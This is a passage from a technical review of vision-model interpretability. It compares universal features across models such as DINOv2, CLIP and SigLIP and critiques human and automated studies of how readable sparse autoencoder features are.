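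$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \bigl\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)} \bigr\rVert_F .$$

If feature 12 is active when DINOv2 processes a photograph of a crowd, the same feature must also help predict what SigLIP and the supervised ViT compute for that photograph. Features therefore come to mean the same thing across the models without a separate matching step.

The shared features ranged from colours and basic shapes to parts, objects and groups of objects. Features common to all three models tended to be more important. DINOv2 had features that the other two lacked, which is consistent with its additional patch-level training target, but its training data and registers could also be responsible.

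The loss favours common features, because a feature that occurs in all three models helps with all three terms of the sum, while one that occurs only in DINOv2 helps with a single term. A universal dictionary is therefore useful for finding what models share, but it gives a biased estimate of how much they share. None of the three models was a masked autoencoder, so it remains unknown whether such a dictionary would capture MAE's pixel detail.

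### Universal dimensions in 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias by analysing each model separately before matching. The study covered 162 vision models, including 99 convolutional models and 51 transformers, and used 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object.

For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of images in the layer before the output. They then approximated this table $S$ by a product $WW^{\top}$, where $W$ has one row per image, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives every image a weight, which might be high for food in one dimension and for anything red in another. Because all models were given the same images, the columns can be compared directly even between networks that are otherwise different.

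For each pair of models, an algorithm matched the 50 dimensions one to one so as to maximise their total agreement. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other models:

$$U(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\bigl(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\bigr),$$

where $w_{m,k}$ is dimension $k$ of model $m$ and $\pi(k)$ is its partner. A correction subtracts the effect of chance, estimated by shuffling the images. Rosetta neurons had no such baseline.

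The universality scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the highest score was only 64% of the practical maximum. Universality is a matter of degree, with no natural cutoff for calculating a percentage of shared features. Eighty percent of models had at least one dimension in the top quarter and at least one in the bottom quarter.

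Human raters looked at the 64 highest-weighted images for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no property common to the images for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped images by meaning, alone or together with appearance. The dimensions that models share are therefore mostly ones people can name, at least near the output.

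Model-specific dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity table as universal ones did (the correlation between universality and contribution was 0.01). Thasarathan and colleagues instead found a strong link between universality and importance. The two teams measure importance differently, and a dictionary trained jointly on three models may also give common features more weight than they have in any one model.

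Mahner and colleagues conclude that neither the objective nor the architecture, training data, size or performance of a model explains the emergence of universal dimensions. This can be consistent with the comparison of 64 models, in which the objective separated groups of similar models, because the two studies measure different things. CLIP and DINO could each have 20 universal dimensions and still differ in the other 30, and models with the same objective could share those 30. Such dimensions would score low when averaged over all 162 models, as would a quirk of a single network. Mahner and colleagues also describe their self-supervised models as one category, which could hide a difference between masked autoencoding and joint-embedding methods. Computing universality within each objective, and then between objectives, would separate features that belong to an objective from those that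 belong to one model.

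## How well people can read the features of each model

Mahner and colleagues grouped their human ratings by how universal a dimension was, not by training objective. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared six ViTs directly in a study with 377 people. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from class labels. The other four were Base-size versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, which the researchers call foundation models because of their large-scale, general-purpose pretraining. People understood the features of the supervised ViT-B best.

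### Forced-choice tests and their flaw

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could interpret single units, such as neurons, in nine networks. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, including a ViT trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT, compared with 50% for guessing. Most differences between networks were not significant. The test was very easy, because the new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. In a further test of two ResNets, accuracy dropped sharply with slightly less extreme images.

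Colin and colleagues argue that people can pass this test without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating examples show corn, a participant can reject the new image that contains corn without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about it. Participants' scores should then have dropped to 50%, but were 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

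The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's own baseline leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. But the reversal depends on using subtraction. ResNet-50 could have scored at most 40 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 at most 46, and both achieved about 57% of that maximum gain. The control experiment is good evidence that raw scores from different models are not comparable, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to read.

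### Pointing at a feature and describing it

The new study tests features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. The autoencoders were trained on the patch tokens of each model's final representation (the penultimate layer in the supervised models). Each autoencoder has 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for the other models, with 38 active per token. To choose features for testing, Colin and colleagues took 559 ImageNet photographs from different categories and, for each one, picked the three features that contributed most to the prediction of a linear ImageNet classifier.

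Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, with a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. In the localizability task, participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph.

The score depends on how the clicked place ranks within the new photograph's heatmap. Let $p$ be the fraction of the image with lower activation than the clicked place, and $p_\mu$ the same fraction for a place with exactly average activation. The score is

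$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on a spot where the feature is more active than in 80% of the image scores 0.75 if the feature is diffuse ($p_\mu=0.6$), but 0.44 if it is concentrated in a small area ($p_\mu=0.9$).

A score of 0.5 corresponds to clicking on a place of average activation, although Colin and colleagues describe it as chance. Random clicks would average $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.45 for the diffuse feature and 0.30 for the concentrated one. The scale is therefore somewhat stricter for concentrated features.

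In the semanticity task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study measures a description's plausibility by its CLIP similarity to crops around the places in the nine photographs where the feature is most active. Unrelated descriptions and crops have an average similarity of 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as measured by a language model. The table gives the medians, with localizability multiplied by 100.

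| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised ViT-B scored significantly higher than each of the four foundation models. The small supervised model barely outscored CLIP and DINOv3 in the click task, though its descriptions scored higher. The two image-text models' scores differ by more than eight points, as do those of the two DINO versions, so a model's family is a poor predictor of how readable its features are.

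DINOv2 scored highest on confidence but last on localizability and agreement, and second to last on plausibility. A researcher who finds most DINOv2 features easy to name could therefore be wrong about many of them.

### What readable features have in common

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that correlate with readability across the six models. The strongest correlate was locality, the degree to which a feature's heatmap concentrates on a small area, with correlations of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense because people can point to something definite when a feature is active on a dog's ear, but when it is active across half the scene, they have to guess what the active regions share.

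Features were also easier to read in models that agreed more with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlation was 0.84 to 0.85 on the THINGS dataset of human similarity judgements and 0.6 to 0.71 on a second dataset, where it was not statistically significant. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict readability, and neither did attending to the same image regions as people.

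With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and the paper tests more than 30 correlations. From the paper's figures, the rank correlation between plausibility and how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations is −0.94, but it would be rash to conclude that accurate autoencoders produce unreadable features. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate properties that vary together across the six models.

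Locality is also calculated from the same kind of heatmap used to score the clicks, so the two measures aren't fully independent. A stronger test would be whether concentrated features are easier to read than diffuse ones within a single model. The study has 545 to 1,305 different features per model, but reports the correlation only across models. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between readability and either localised or sparse activation in individual neurons and convolutional channels. They didn't study autoencoder features, so the results don't directly conflict.

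The paper links DINOv3's better score to a training objective that promotes local features, presumably Gram anchoring, but CLIP scored just as well in the click task without such an objective. High-norm tokens could make some features less local, but they can't explain DINOv2's low score because its Base model has none.

The study finds no significant correlation between readability and performance in ImageNet classification, segmentation or object grouping. But the correlations were −0.48 to −0.60 for classification and −0.54 to −0.77 for segmentation. With six models, these results are consistent with either a substantial negative relationship or none.

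A much larger automated comparison did find that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have less readable features, with a correlation of about −0.55 across 835 networks. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants in the forced-choice test with a model of image similarity. The automated scores closely match the earlier human ones, so they probably also give credit for correct answers reached by elimination. All 835 networks had at least some training on ImageNet labels, which makes the comparison less useful for separating the effects of different training objectives.

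### Are class labels the reason?

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation-style pretraining itself makes features harder for people to read, since the gap appears with and without language supervision. Their comparison can't separate the effect of training without class labels from the effects of other differences between the models, including their training data. Adding the original DINO would help, because it was trained without labels but only on ImageNet.

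The choice of features may also favour the supervised models. All the tested features matter for ImageNet classification, which is what those models learned to do. In a label-trained network, such features may closely match the classes, which have names and usually correspond to one visible object. Features that matter for depth estimation or caption matching might produce a different ranking. The authors used the same photographs to choose features in every model, so that the features would play similar roles, but they don't report a test with another task.

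The click task has a related problem, because someone who clicks on the main object will often score well if the feature helps to identify that object. This shortcut would raise scores most for models whose important features cover the labelled object. Removing the other image used in the forced-choice test doesn't prevent it. The paper reports no control with uninformative examples for the click task, although that control revealed the problem with the forced-choice test.

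Colin and colleagues do check several other parts of the method:

| Change | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Second autoencoder for each model, keeping only features found in both | Localizability changes by at most 3.3 points; both supervised models stay ahead |
| Full photographs instead of crops for plausibility | Both supervised models stay ahead |
| Six other image-text models to score plausibility | Supervised ViT-B stays first among the Base models and SigLIP last |
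| HSIC heatmaps instead of RISE heatmaps to score clicks | ViT-B stays first, but ViT-S falls below DINOv3 and CLIP |

The plausibility tests make it unlikely that the supervised models lead because of CLIP's particular preferences or because the crops cut off part of a diffuse feature. The autoencoder test also supports the ranking, though only about half of the features in CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared in the second dictionary.

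Changing the heatmap method affects the results more than the paper's summary suggests. Colin and colleagues rescored the original clicks with HSIC, another method for estimating which parts of an image affect a feature. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and its lead over CLIP from 6.3 to 1.6. ViT-S fell to 69.2, three points below DINOv3 and CLIP. The rankings from the two methods have a correlation of 0.71, which is not significant with six models. DINOv2 and SigLIP remain at the bottom, so their low scores are more reliable than the supervised models' advantage over CLIP and DINOv3.

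The study tests only the final representation. The models could rank differently at earlier layers, particularly since the last layers of some models specialise in their training task. In the 2023 test, features in the later layers of the CLIP ViT were clearly easier to read than those in the early layers, but the trend was much weaker in the ImageNet-trained ViT.

No masked autoencoder was tested either. Testing MAE would be especially informative because its attention stays fairly local in late layers, but its tokens identify objects poorly in clustering tests. If its features were concentrated but hard to describe, that would help separate the effect of locality from the effect of human-like categories.

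### Automated comparisons

Automated studies do not settle which model's features are easiest to read. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared a ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP using a language model in place of human readers. The method divides each image into a 4 by 4 grid and captions every cell. The language model guesses a feature's meaning from the captions and activations in five images, then predicts the feature's activations in other images. The readability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

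They also computed the monosemanticity score, which uses an image encoder to measure the similarity of the images that activate a feature. The table gives both scores on a subset of ImageNet for three types of sparse autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | Readability: ViT / DINOv2 / SigLIP | Monosemanticity: ViT / DINOv2 / SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 / 0.28 / 0.35 | 0.081 / 0.006 / 0.003 |
| TopK | 0.05 / 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.049 / 0.003 / 0.002 |
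| Matching pursuit | 0.42 / 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.010 / 0.001 / 0.0004 |

The ViT ranks first on monosemanticity every time, in line with the human study. It usually doesn't rank first on the language model's score, and with TopK autoencoders, the type Colin and colleagues used, it ranks last. A survey of 16 people supports the language-model method, since their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the survey covered only two features.

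The agreement between monosemanticity and the human ranking is also weak evidence. In a user study with 71 annotators, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that people almost always agreed with the monosemanticity score when two features differed greatly on it, but only slightly more often than chance when the difference was small. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the scores depend strongly on the encoder used to measure image similarity. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same average score for trained autoencoders, untrained autoencoders and random activations.

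Other studies give mixed evidence on whether CLIP's or DINOv2's features are easier to read. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes CLIP's features as abstractions that hold across visual styles and DINOv2's as finer and more tied to one style, which fits CLIP's higher scores with human readers. But when *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mapped image patches to features of a language model, DINOv2 placed concepts on the correct patches more accurately than CLIP did. DINOv2 can do well on this test and still have features that people misread, because the test measures whether a known concept appears in the right place, while Colin and colleagues' click task measures whether people can work out an unknown feature from examples.
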